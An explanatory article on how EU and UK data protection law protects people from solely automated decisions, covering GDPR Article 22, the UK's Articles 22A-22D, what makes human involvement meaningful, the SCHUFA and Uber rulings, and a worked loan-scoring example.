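# Human intervention, data access and explanation as safeguards against automated decisions

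## What is an automated decision, and what does the law promise?

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make decisions about people from data about them, often without anyone considering the individual case. Banks use it to grant or refuse loans, employers to screen job applicants, delivery and ride-hailing platforms to suspend workers' accounts, and public bodies to flag benefit claims. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *What is ADM?* (2026) that automation can make decisions quicker and more consistent. The ICO also warns that it can spread one error, such as an out-of-date record, across large numbers of people who may not know that a system has profiled them.

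Data protection law, which governs how organisations use information about people, gives three linked protections to those affected by automated decisions. They can obtain intervention from a human with the power to change the outcome, and they can find out which data the organisation used. The organisation must also explain how the system works and how it reached its result. In the European Union, these protections come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), and centre on Article 22. The United Kingdom kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU, and has since rewritten that article.

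### The basic terms

The GDPR does not define a *decision*. Draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), interprets the word broadly, as a conclusion reached after some analysis, which may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. A lettings platform makes a decision when its system analyses someone's letting history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour, and then blocks the lease. In the ICO's view, a card terminal that rejects a type of card does not make a decision, because the shop chose in advance which cards to accept. In *Minding the machine*, a study of an earlier EU rule, Bygrave (2000) argued that calling an output "advice" does not in itself take it outside the law. The test is whether the organisation is likely to act on it.

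*Profiling* is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The ICO gives the example of an insurer that analyses drivers' social media posts, infers from the wording who drives safely, and turns the inference into a risk score. Producing the score is profiling, while using it to set the premium is a decision.

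A *solely automated decision* is one in which no human takes a meaningful part. For example, a factory's software might predict each worker's productivity and set the pay for every shift, with no manager reviewing or adjusting the figure. People write the programs, so "solely" cannot mean that no human was ever involved, and Bygrave pointed out that so strict a reading would leave the rule with no practical effect. On Bygrave's reading, the term even covers a decision that an employee formally signs, if nobody actively assessed the machine's result first. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those recruiting with automation were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising it (quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*).

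A *significant decision* has a legal effect, or an effect of similar weight. Refusing a visa or a housing benefit changes someone's legal position. Automatically refusing an online credit application does not, but the ICO treats it as similarly significant because it affects the person's finances. A film recommendation is normally not significant. The same system may have trivial effects on some people and serious effects on others. In that case, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to everybody, unless the organisation is confident that it can tell the two groups apart.

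The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it owes the legal duties. A bank that buys scoring software and runs it on its loan applicants is a controller. An applicant who is refused a loan can therefore complain to the bank and need not track down the firm that wrote the software.

### From France in 1978 to the GDPR

The rule has its roots in France, where a law of January 1978 already contained something like each of the three modern protections. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) is the final text of the bill. Under Article 2, if a decision involved assessing human behaviour, a court could not base it on an automated profile of the person. Public authorities and private firms could use such a profile, but not as their only basis. Later laws dropped this distinction between courts and other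 bodies. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest both the information and the reasoning in automated processing whose results an organisation used against them. If someone disputed a record, the organisation holding it generally bore the burden of proof, unless the information had come from that person or with their agreement.

Only a few countries had similar rules before 1995, when the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive, which each member state had to write into its own legislation. Article 15 covered significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects such as a person's creditworthiness, conduct or work performance. Bygrave quotes two reasons that the European Commission gave for the rule while the directive was being drafted. The first was that people lose the capacity to influence decisions about them if powerful institutions judge only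 their "data shadow". The second was that software output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This second danger arises when a person takes part in the decision, but Article 15 covered such decisions only if that person's role was a formality.

A companion provision, Article 12(a), gave people a right to know the logic of these decisions. Bygrave concluded that organisations therefore had to understand their own systems and document, at the least, which categories of data they used and what role each played.

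Article 15 was weaker than it looked. It required member states to create a right, but a state could comply by letting people object, in which case automated decisions went ahead until somebody did. According to Bygrave, even a successful objection only required the controller to review the criteria behind the decision critically, not to change them. There was also an exception for contracts, which applied where the person had got what they asked for or where suitable safeguards existed, according to the text in the legal database Better Regulation. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) describes Article 15 as a provision that authorities rarely enforced and organisations easily circumvented.

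The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018 and binds organisations in every member state directly. Its Article 22 appears from its wording to offer stronger protection, according to Mendoza and Bygrave's *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2017). One change is that Article 22 says an automated decision may include profiling, whereas the directive's Article 15 covered only decisions that involved evaluating personal aspects.

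### Article 22 step by step

Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is both solely automated and significant. The prevailing reading is that this is a general prohibition, which binds the controller whether or not anyone complains, although the wording suggests a right that someone has to invoke. For this reading, Lazcoz and de Hert cite guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, formerly the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, and judgments of the district courts in The Hague and Amsterdam. They note that Luca Tosoni disagrees and reads the paragraph as a right to object. Under a prohibition, a lender needs a legal ground before it starts using the system. If applicants had only a right to object, the lender could automate every refusal and wait for objections, even though applicants may not know that software made the decision.

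Paragraph 2 lifts the prohibition in three situations:

- **Contract.** The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller.
- **Law.** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the person.
- **Explicit consent.** The person has expressly agreed.

Each exception requires safeguards, but they differ. A controller relying on contract or consent must provide at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, the GDPR sets no such minimum and leaves the "suitable measures" to the legislature. Lazcoz and de Hert report that member states have taken different approaches. This matters most for benefits, tax and other public decisions, where a statute is the most likely ground.

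The minimum list has had some effect. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million over the algorithms that managed its riders. Among other violations, the authority found that the company had relied on contractual necessity without providing the required safeguards.

Paragraph 4 adds a stricter rule for the GDPR's special categories of personal data, such as data on health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. In addition to one of the three exceptions, the controller needs either the person's explicit consent to the use of this data or a substantial public interest with a basis in law, and must have suitable safeguards in place. For example, an insurer could not automate refusals based on medical records merely by arguing that it had to assess risk before signing a contract.

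Lazcoz and de Hert repeat another scholar's comparison of Article 22 to Swiss cheese because of its large holes. The comparison fairly describes the article's scope. Much everyday commerce relies on contracts or consent, so in practice many people are protected by the safeguards rather than the prohibition.

Article 22 of the GDPR still stands as the EU adopted it. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) believes they would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, while the European Parliament had yet to settle its own.

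### The UK model since February 2026

In the UK, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A UK lender that wants software alone to refuse loans no longer has to fit the decision under one of the old exceptions for contract, law or explicit consent. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, as any controller does, and must provide the safeguards.

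Article 22B keeps two restrictions on significant decisions. In both cases, a controller that cannot meet the conditions can comply by involving a person in the process.

In the UK too, a controller may fully automate a decision based even partly on special category data only if the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data it is based on, or if the decision meets a test of substantial public interest. In the second case, the decision must also be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

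The other restriction has no exceptions. A controller may not leave a decision to software alone if its processing for that decision relies, even in part, on a "recognised legitimate interest". These interests are public-interest purposes that the law approves in advance, so a controller relying on one does not have to assess the impact on people's rights.

Under Article 22C, the controller must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These four safeguards apply to every significant decision that is solely automated and based on personal data, including decisions authorised by statute, for which the GDPR sets no minimum list of safeguards. On paper, UK law lets controllers automate decisions in more circumstances than EU law does, but requires somewhat broader safeguards afterwards.

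Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that a given type of case does or does not have meaningful human involvement, or that a type of decision does or does not have a similarly significant effect. Either declaration could bring a whole class of decisions under the safeguards or remove one from them. Ministers may also add to the four safeguards or specify measures that do not satisfy them, but they may not use that power to amend Article 22C itself.

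Police and intelligence work has separate rules in the same Act. For the police, a decision counts as significant only if it has an adverse effect, and a force may set aside the usual safeguards where it needs to, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The standard for human involvement is much lower for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence the result. If there is such an opportunity, the decision is not entirely automated, even if nobody uses it.

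Organisations are applying the new articles without final guidance. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November 2026, still lists the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A new Information Commission has also replaced the ICO, according to a headline in Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026).

### A loan case, from notice to challenge

An invented case shows where each protection applies. A lender scores every applicant with a fixed formula and approves anyone who reaches 540:

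Score = 500 + 3 × income in thousands of euros − 45 × missed payments − 60 if the applicant moved within the past year

The applicant earns €36,000, has one missed payment on file and moved recently. The score is 500 + 108 − 45 − 60 = 503, and the software refuses the loan without anyone reviewing the application. But the missed payment belongs to a previous tenant at the applicant's address. With a correct file, the score would be 548 and the applicant would get the loan.

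The formula uses no machine learning, but the ICO notes that a system can fall within the rules without a complex algorithm or AI. The formula evaluates the applicant's finances and reliability, which is profiling. The refusal is a significant decision made without human involvement. In the EU, the lender would have to rely on contract or explicit consent and provide the minimum safeguards. The formula uses no special category data, so in the UK the lender would need neither ground, provided that it did not rely on a recognised legitimate interest. It would still have to provide the four safeguards of Article 22C.

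The protections fall at different points in the applicant's dealings with the lender. The GDPR's duties to announce automated decision-making sit in Articles 13(2)(f) and 14(2)(g), and the matching right of access in Article 15(1)(h), as the cross-references in *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, a commentary chapter, set out. (Article 15 of the GDPR shares only its number with Article 15 of the old directive.)

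| Stage | Protection | Main provisions | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Notice of automated decision-making, with an ex-ante explanation of how the system works | GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | The lender tells applicants that a score will decide |
| During | Human involvement, which if meaningful takes the decision outside the rules | GDPR Article 22(1); UK Article 22A | Nobody is involved |
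| After | Right of access to the data and the logic, with an ex-post explanation of the outcome | GDPR Article 15; UK Article 22C for information about the decision | The applicant finds the missed payment and learns what it cost |
| After | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, and contest | GDPR Article 22(3); UK Article 22C | A loan officer reconsiders the refusal |

In the table, "human involvement" means taking part in making the decision, while "human intervention" is a safeguard that follows a solely automated one. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this distinction critical. A loan officer who properly weighed the file before the refusal would have kept the case outside Article 22, whereas one who looks at it afterwards at the applicant's request is carrying out a duty under that article.

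An applicant can use the right of access to check their file before a decision, but few people would think to do so until they are refused. After a refusal, an applicant who obtains the data before asking for human intervention can point to the missed payment, show that it is someone else's, and ask the loan officer to decide without it. If they ask without having seen the file, the officer may run the same formula on the same record and get 503 again.

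## When is human involvement meaningful?

Regulators and courts use "meaningful" to distinguish a review that could change the outcome from one done in name only. A loan officer who reruns the same formula on the same wrong record, and gets 503 again, has reviewed the case in name only. Whether human involvement is meaningful matters both before a decision takes effect and when someone challenges it, but the legal consequences differ between the two stages.

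### Involvement and intervention

*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the ICO's draft guidance, distinguishes human involvement from human intervention. If a human is meaningfully involved in a decision, the special rules don't apply, however serious the outcome. Intervention happens after a solely automated decision, when the person affected requests it. The controller must then have someone look at the case, and a different result must be possible. The controller must normally act on the request within a month.

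An organisation therefore has an incentive to describe a quick glance as involvement. For example, a lender that can show meaningful involvement in a refusal does not owe the applicant the four safeguards of Article 22C. The Article 29 Working Party foresaw this in its guidelines on automated decisions (WP251, last revised in February 2018). It wrote that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and that a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles and has no actual influence on the result. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the main passages.

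Offering a review after an automated decision does not count as meaningful human involvement in it. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose algorithm decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit. Nobody looks at an individual case unless the customer challenges the outcome, so the original decision has no meaningful involvement from a person.

Spot checks count as neither human involvement nor human intervention. If a lender's software refuses 10,000 applications and staff check every twentieth one, they never see the other 9,500, which is why the ICO does not accept ad hoc checks as involvement. The ICO explains that intervention is a right which a person actively exercises after receiving information about the decision. A spot check is started by the lender, and the applicant may never hear of it. An applicant whose file was checked can still ask for a review,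 and may bring evidence that the checker did not have.

Spot checks are still useful for finding faults in a system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, discusses them in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). When there are too many decisions to examine individually, staff can review a representative sample. But a wrong decision may already have caused harm by the time staff review it, and errors outside the sample can go unnoticed, especially if the system performs badly for a small group. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

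The term for the human role that keeps a decision from being solely automated varies between countries. The ICO calls it "involvement", while the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), calls it "intervention" in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which it put out for consultation in March 2025. By July 2025 the AP had turned its work into guidelines, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

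### Seven conditions

Article 22 of the GDPR does not define meaningful involvement. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both the GDPR and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, fall short on the quality of human oversight. Regulators have tried to supply a definition. Under WP251, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The AEPD adds independence and time, and the ICO puts more weight on timing and records. The EDPS uses four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues: a way to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to act on it, and "fitting intentions", meaning the reviewer is trying to reduce the risks to the people affected.

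Together, these texts yield seven conditions: authority, competence, access to the data, time, independence, involvement before the decision takes effect, and a record. They do not bind the courts. The EDPS says expressly that it is not offering a legal interpretation, and the UK guidance is still a draft. The ICO published it on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). The final text will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

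**Authority.** The reviewer must have the power to change the outcome. The AEPD, which calls this "competence", gives the example of a prisoner applying for parole. The report on the prisoner includes an algorithm's prediction of reoffending, and a judge makes the decision. A prison officer who handles the case cannot change the prediction or the ruling, so the officer's presence adds nothing.

A reviewer needs to understand both the subject and the automated system. The AEPD would want a reviewer disputing an automated diagnosis to be a health professional from the relevant specialty. The ICO expects reviewers to be trained in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The EDPS recommends showing staff examples of the system failing. It cites research in which this reduced automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

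**Access to the data.** Reviewers need the facts behind the output and a way to find facts that the system left out. The AEPD's list includes the individual's data, the way the organisation collected it, and any context the system ignored. However, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests masking sensitive data that the review does not strictly require.

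**Time.** The AEPD imagines an employee who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. In an eight-hour day, the employee would have to read and analyse about 21 pages a minute. The time needed depends on the task. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether it shows an offence. The ICO does not list time among its criteria, but it describes them as non-exhaustive. A reviewer who has no time to read the relevant data also cannot take it into account.

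**Independence.** Formal authority to change a decision has little effect if staff face pressure not to use it. The AEPD warns about organisations that discourage doubts about an expensive system, limit how many decisions staff may dispute, or penalise staff who dispute them. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued supposed overpayments of welfare, staff had the formal power to correct debt notices. However, performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many employees processed them without a proper review.

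Involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. The ICO does not count merely typing in the data as meaningful involvement, nor designing the system, which happens long before any decision about a particular person. The AEPD notes that some effects follow too fast for any review, for example when a system decides whether someone may board a flight. Human intervention, by definition, follows the original decision, so the ICO wants the reviewer to assess the reconsidered decision before the organisation applies it.

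The ICO advises organisations to record how a person took part in a decision or reviewed it. WP251 adds that a controller should identify the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it happens, in its data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. The GDPR also requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply, and a controller without records may be unable to do so even if someone did review the case.

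### What would prove each condition

The EDPS checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions rather than a formal compliance test, but it suggests what proof might look like. The table draws on the checklist and on the regulators' criteria.

| Condition | Evidence that it is met | Evidence that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A task description that expressly allows overrides, and cases in which reviewers used the power | Reviewers can only confirm the result or pass it on |
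| Competence | Training records that cover known failures, and tests of how reviewers decide without the software | Reviewers cannot explain what the system measures or leaves out |
| Access to the data | Logs showing that reviewers opened the underlying file | The screen shows a score or flag and nothing else |
| Time | A maximum workload per shift, and measured time per case | Targets that allow less time than it takes to read a file |
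| Independence | Protection for staff who overrule or halt the system | Managers cap overrides or penalise staff for them |
| Timing before effect | Time stamps that place the review before the effect | The account closes or the payment stops first |
| A record | Reasons for individual decisions, and override logs that auditors sample | A signature or click without reasons |

An organisation's override rate, the share of outputs that its reviewers change, is hard to interpret as a measure of meaningful involvement. An external audit of VioGén, the Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether officers exercise their own judgment. A high override rate may mean that the system itself is faulty. The ICO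 suspects a fault if people who challenge decisions regularly win, and the EDPS would keep a system out of use if it needs frequent human correction to work properly.

An organisation can get better evidence by planting errors in cases whose correct answer it already knows and measuring how often reviewers notice them, as long as the test harms no real person. It can also have reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's output. Such tests matter because experiments on professional reviewers have found that even qualified people often follow wrong advice.

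The type of system also affects how much proof is needed. UK controllers must consider how far a decision relies on profiling when they judge whether human involvement is meaningful. The ICO explains that profiling is often complex, so reviewers may struggle to explain or challenge the result. The EDPS goes further and recommends presuming that decisions are automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation would then supervise the system as if it made the decisions alone. This is good-practice advice and is stricter than WP251, under which a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews a recommendation and takes other factors into account.

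Practice seems to fall short of these standards. In its *ADM impact assessment* (2026), the ICO acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The software that produces a score and the people who act on it often belong to different organisations. A credit agency may calculate the score and a bank may decide on the loan, and each can then deny having made an automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, known as the SCHUFA case.

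SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the authority to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

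The Court read "decision" in Article 22(1) broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. It found the condition of automation met because SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. To assess the effects, it relied on the German court's finding that banks drew "strongly" on the score and that a low one led to a refusal in almost all cases. Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision, made by SCHUFA.

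The Court also considered what would follow if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would not have to explain it, because it would not have made an automated decision. The bank might have to give an explanation but would generally not have the information to do so. OQ would get an explanation from neither, and companies could get around Article 22 by dividing the work.

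The Court also described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned does not invoke it. This supports the reading of most authorities over Tosoni's view that people have only a right to object. The Court further held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the three safeguards that Article 22 requires for decisions based on contract or consent, which closes much of the gap for decisions made under a statute.

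The Court did not decide how much a bank employee must do, because it treated the agency as making the decision, and nobody there reviewed individual scores. On its reasoning, the result depends on how much the lender relies on the score. If the lender in the loan example bought the score of 503 from an agency and refused everyone below 540, the agency would have made the decision. If a loan officer regularly approved people below 540 after studying their income and bank statements, the score might no longer play a determining role. The Court gave no percentage at which that happens. UK courts may take the judgment into account but are not bound by it.

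### The Amsterdam deactivation ruling

Uber argued that people had made the decisions to deactivate four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, describes the process that Uber presented to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. Software used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of an operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's findings. WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)* (2021), which covers the earlier proceedings, reports that the two employees had to agree.

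On paper, this process meets several of the conditions, because two people with authority had to look beyond the signal before ending the relationship. On 4 April 2023 the court nevertheless ruled that Uber had infringed Article 22 by making the decisions about three of the drivers solely by automated means. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome. The court also saw no evidence that the company had contacted these drivers or given them a chance to respond, and its deactivation messages did not specify what the drivers had done.

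WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023) adds that the risk team worked in Kraków, and that Uber had not shown its investigations to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". There were also no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and used that conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

In the fourth driver's case, however, Uber had told the driver which behaviour led to the deactivation, and nobody disputed that a personal interview had taken place beforehand. The court considered it sufficiently plausible that a human had really taken part, and did not find an infringement.

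The ruling depended on the evidence of human involvement, and the court did not hold that two reviewers in a remote office can never be enough. Neither Article 22 nor the ICO's criteria for involvement require an interview. But an interview leaves evidence that a person was involved, while an internal protocol only shows what employees were supposed to do. A reviewer who speaks to the driver can also learn something the software missed.

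The ICO's own example sets a lower standard. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement without mentioning any conversation with the employee or any evidence from outside the system. A manager who only recounted the late arrivals could not discover that the clock was wrong or that the employee had permission to be late. An employer that relied on the example alone might have trouble convincing a court as demanding as the one in Amsterdam that the manager's involvement was meaningful.

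### The 2026 fine

In August 2026 the AP fined Uber B.V. and Uber Technologies Inc. €824,990,000 in a case about automated deactivations of drivers. The French data protection authority (CNIL), which cooperated in the case, summarises the findings in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's systems deactivated some drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and others temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The AP found no human intervention at all in these decisions. It considered their effects significant because drivers with a blocked account could no longer earn money on the platform.

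The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association representing more than 170 drivers, complained to the CNIL. The Dutch authority (AP) took the lead because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the infringements date from 2018 to 2022 and that the AP also found Uber had not adequately informed drivers about the automated decisions. According to the AP, Uber has since stopped the practice.

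Uber disputes the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivation for low ratings, and said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts for this reason in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports a weaker statement, that Uber *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. This doesn't rule out automated deactivation in the period up to 2022, which the AP's finding covers.

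Uber's argument that suspensions were brief does not rebut the finding on timing. If software blocks an account and an employee examines it two days later, the driver has already lost two days' income. The employee may have been meaningfully involved in the later decision to close or restore the account, but not in the suspension. The number of drivers is relevant to the size of the fine, not to whether Uber broke the rule. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, a little under half of the legal maximum of 4%.

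Uber has appealed, according to PPC Land, so the regulator's findings may not be upheld in full. The same outlet cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge.

### Three hard cases

Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads only the first 20 applications. The recruiter may be meaningfully involved in choosing among those 20, but the ranking alone determined the outcome for the other 380, because nobody considered them. The ICO wants a human to apply its criteria "every time they make a decision about a person", so carefully reviewing the first 20 applications does not count as meaningful involvement in rejecting the rest.

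The employer might reply that the recruiter could have scrolled further down. The recruiter did have the authority and access to review those applications, but did not review them. The employer might also say that a manager chose to shortlist 20 people, but this only fixed the number of places, and the software selected who got them. A rule that rejects every applicant without a driving licence is different because, on the ICO's reasoning about payment cards, the employer has made that decision in advance and the system only applies it.

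To avoid making solely automated decisions, an employer would need someone to consider each rejected applicant before the rejection takes effect. It could instead accept that the rejections are automated and provide the safeguards. Many of the employers the ICO spoke with appear to do neither.

Whether two minutes is enough for a clerk to review a fraud flag depends on what happens after the review. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the Dutch government that public bodies may use automated risk selection without specific legislation if a meaningful human assessment follows. They must also have investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand, and must reassess it periodically. According to a parliamentary paper from the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house, the selection may serve only to assess whether action such as asking questions or gathering information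 is needed. Any consequences for the person must wait until after the manual stage.

Two minutes may be enough for a clerk to decide whether to ask a claimant for a payslip. It is unlikely to be enough to decide whether to stop a benefit, which could require reading a claim history, comparing income records and considering an explanation. The same clerk could therefore be meaningfully involved in the first decision but not the second. If the system suspends the payment as soon as it flags the claim, even a long review comes too late to prevent the suspension.

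None of the regulators' texts sets a minimum review time. An agency could measure how long reviews take when staff have no quota, and compare that with the time it allows. It could also check whether clerks clear fewer flags late in a shift or when the queue is long. If staff agree with the system more often when they have less time, workload is probably determining some of the decisions.

**A reviewer needs to see the file as well as the score.** The loan officer's screen shows a score of 503, a pass mark of 540 and a button to approve the loan. The officer has the authority to press it, and may have plenty of experience and time, but nothing on the screen would justify doing so. A breakdown of the score would help a little, because it would show that one missed payment had lowered the score by 45 points. But the officer would still need the underlying record, with its name and dates, to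 discover that the payment belonged to a previous tenant.

This review does not meet the requirement in WP251 to consider all the relevant data. It also fails as human intervention, because the ICO advises controllers to give reviewers all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, and to ask them to consider any new evidence from the person affected. A controller that buys its scores may be unable to give reviewers that data, as the SCHUFA case showed.

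The answer is less clear if the officer cannot see how the agency calculated the score but has the applicant's payslips, bank statements and explanation. An officer who weighs this evidence and sometimes departs from the score is using other factors, as WP251 envisages, so the involvement could be meaningful. That would be much harder to argue if the officer read the documents but still refused everyone who scored below 540.

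### Officials who merely sign

In the UK, an official who signs whatever the software proposes may also breach an older rule of public law, which requires public decision-makers to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding. Lawyers associate this rule with *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*, a House of Lords case reported in 1977. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats this "duty of inquiry" as part of the common law on rationality, under which courts review whether a public body acted reasonably.

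When Parliament gives a decision to a particular authority or official, they must find out enough to answer the legal question, such as whether a claimant is entitled to housing support. An official who signs a recommendation without knowing its basis has made no inquiry, even though their name is on the decision. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies this duty to inquire to councils. A council may struggle to defend its decision if it cannot explain where an AI system's key inputs came from, or whether they are relevant and of good quality.

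The *Tameside* duty could help claimants where data protection law does not. A claimant who relies on Article 22A has to show that the decision was both significant and solely automated, and the authority will point to an official's signature to argue that it was not solely automated. Under *Tameside*, the claimant can accept that an official made the decision and argue that the official knew too little to make it. If the claim succeeds, a court can set the decision aside, whereas Article 22C entitles the claimant to a review by the same authority.

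The argument is limited because the duty applies only to public decision-makers, so it would not help Uber's drivers or a bank's customers. The duty also requires only reasonable steps. An authority that had tested its software thoroughly and kept checking its data could argue that an official may rely on the result without investigating every file again. The argument is strongest against an official who knows nothing about the system and has no way to find out.

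Mondaq's *AI and public law* reports that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, thinks judicial review by the courts may not be well suited to automated decision-making. The Commission also considers it unsettled whether public bodies may lawfully use automation to carry out particular statutory functions.

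## Why do critics treat human intervention as the central safeguard?

Courts and data protection authorities repeatedly examine whether a person with the power to decide has actually considered the case. Digital rights groups, trade unions and consumer bodies that oppose looser rules on automated decisions centre their argument on that person's involvement. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, a position paper on proposed changes to the GDPR, describes meaningful human intervention as "a central protective element" of Article 22. Some of the arguments for this view are stronger than others.

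### The argument for a human

A scoring model rates people by their resemblance to past cases, using the facts its designers chose to record and weights that suited earlier borrowers, claimants or employees. The lender's formula deducts 60 points from anyone who moved within the past year, but it has no field for the reason. A loan officer can ask, learn that the applicant moved to take a permanent job, and decide that the usual inference does not apply. The designers could add a field for new jobs, but someone would first have to notice that a new job matters, and other applicants will have moved for different reasons.

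Information and a right to contest are of little use unless somebody can act on them. The applicant may obtain the file, find the previous tenant's missed payment and write to the lender. If the staff who read the letter cannot alter the record or approve the loan, the score stays at 503. Some outcomes can be changed without a human. For example, a lender could let applicants upload a tenancy agreement, and have software delete the disputed entry and recalculate the score as 548. But a lender can only automate corrections for mistakes it has foreseen, so a person has to deal with the rest.

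Critics also want someone to answer for the decision. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, says Article 22 exists so that a human remains answerable for outcomes that change lives. The controller is already liable in law, whether or not a person took part. But an individual decision-maker can also give reasons for a particular refusal, and a manager or tribunal can question them. However, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on the person nearest to it, even if that person had little control. A clerk who signs 200 refusals a day may therefore do more to shield the organisation from blame than to protect applicants.

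Being judged wholly by a machine may also offend a person's dignity, even if the result is correct. On this view, an organisation that refuses someone a home or a job owes them another person's attention, and should not treat them merely as a set of attributes. In *The right to a human in the loop*, Meg Leta Jones (2017) finds this idea behind European data protection law, and contrasts it with an American tradition that valued full automation as fair and objective. The dignity argument does not depend on humans deciding more accurately, so evidence about error rates cannot refute it. But people may disagree about what respect requires, and someone who has dealt with a prejudiced official might prefer to be judged by a machine.

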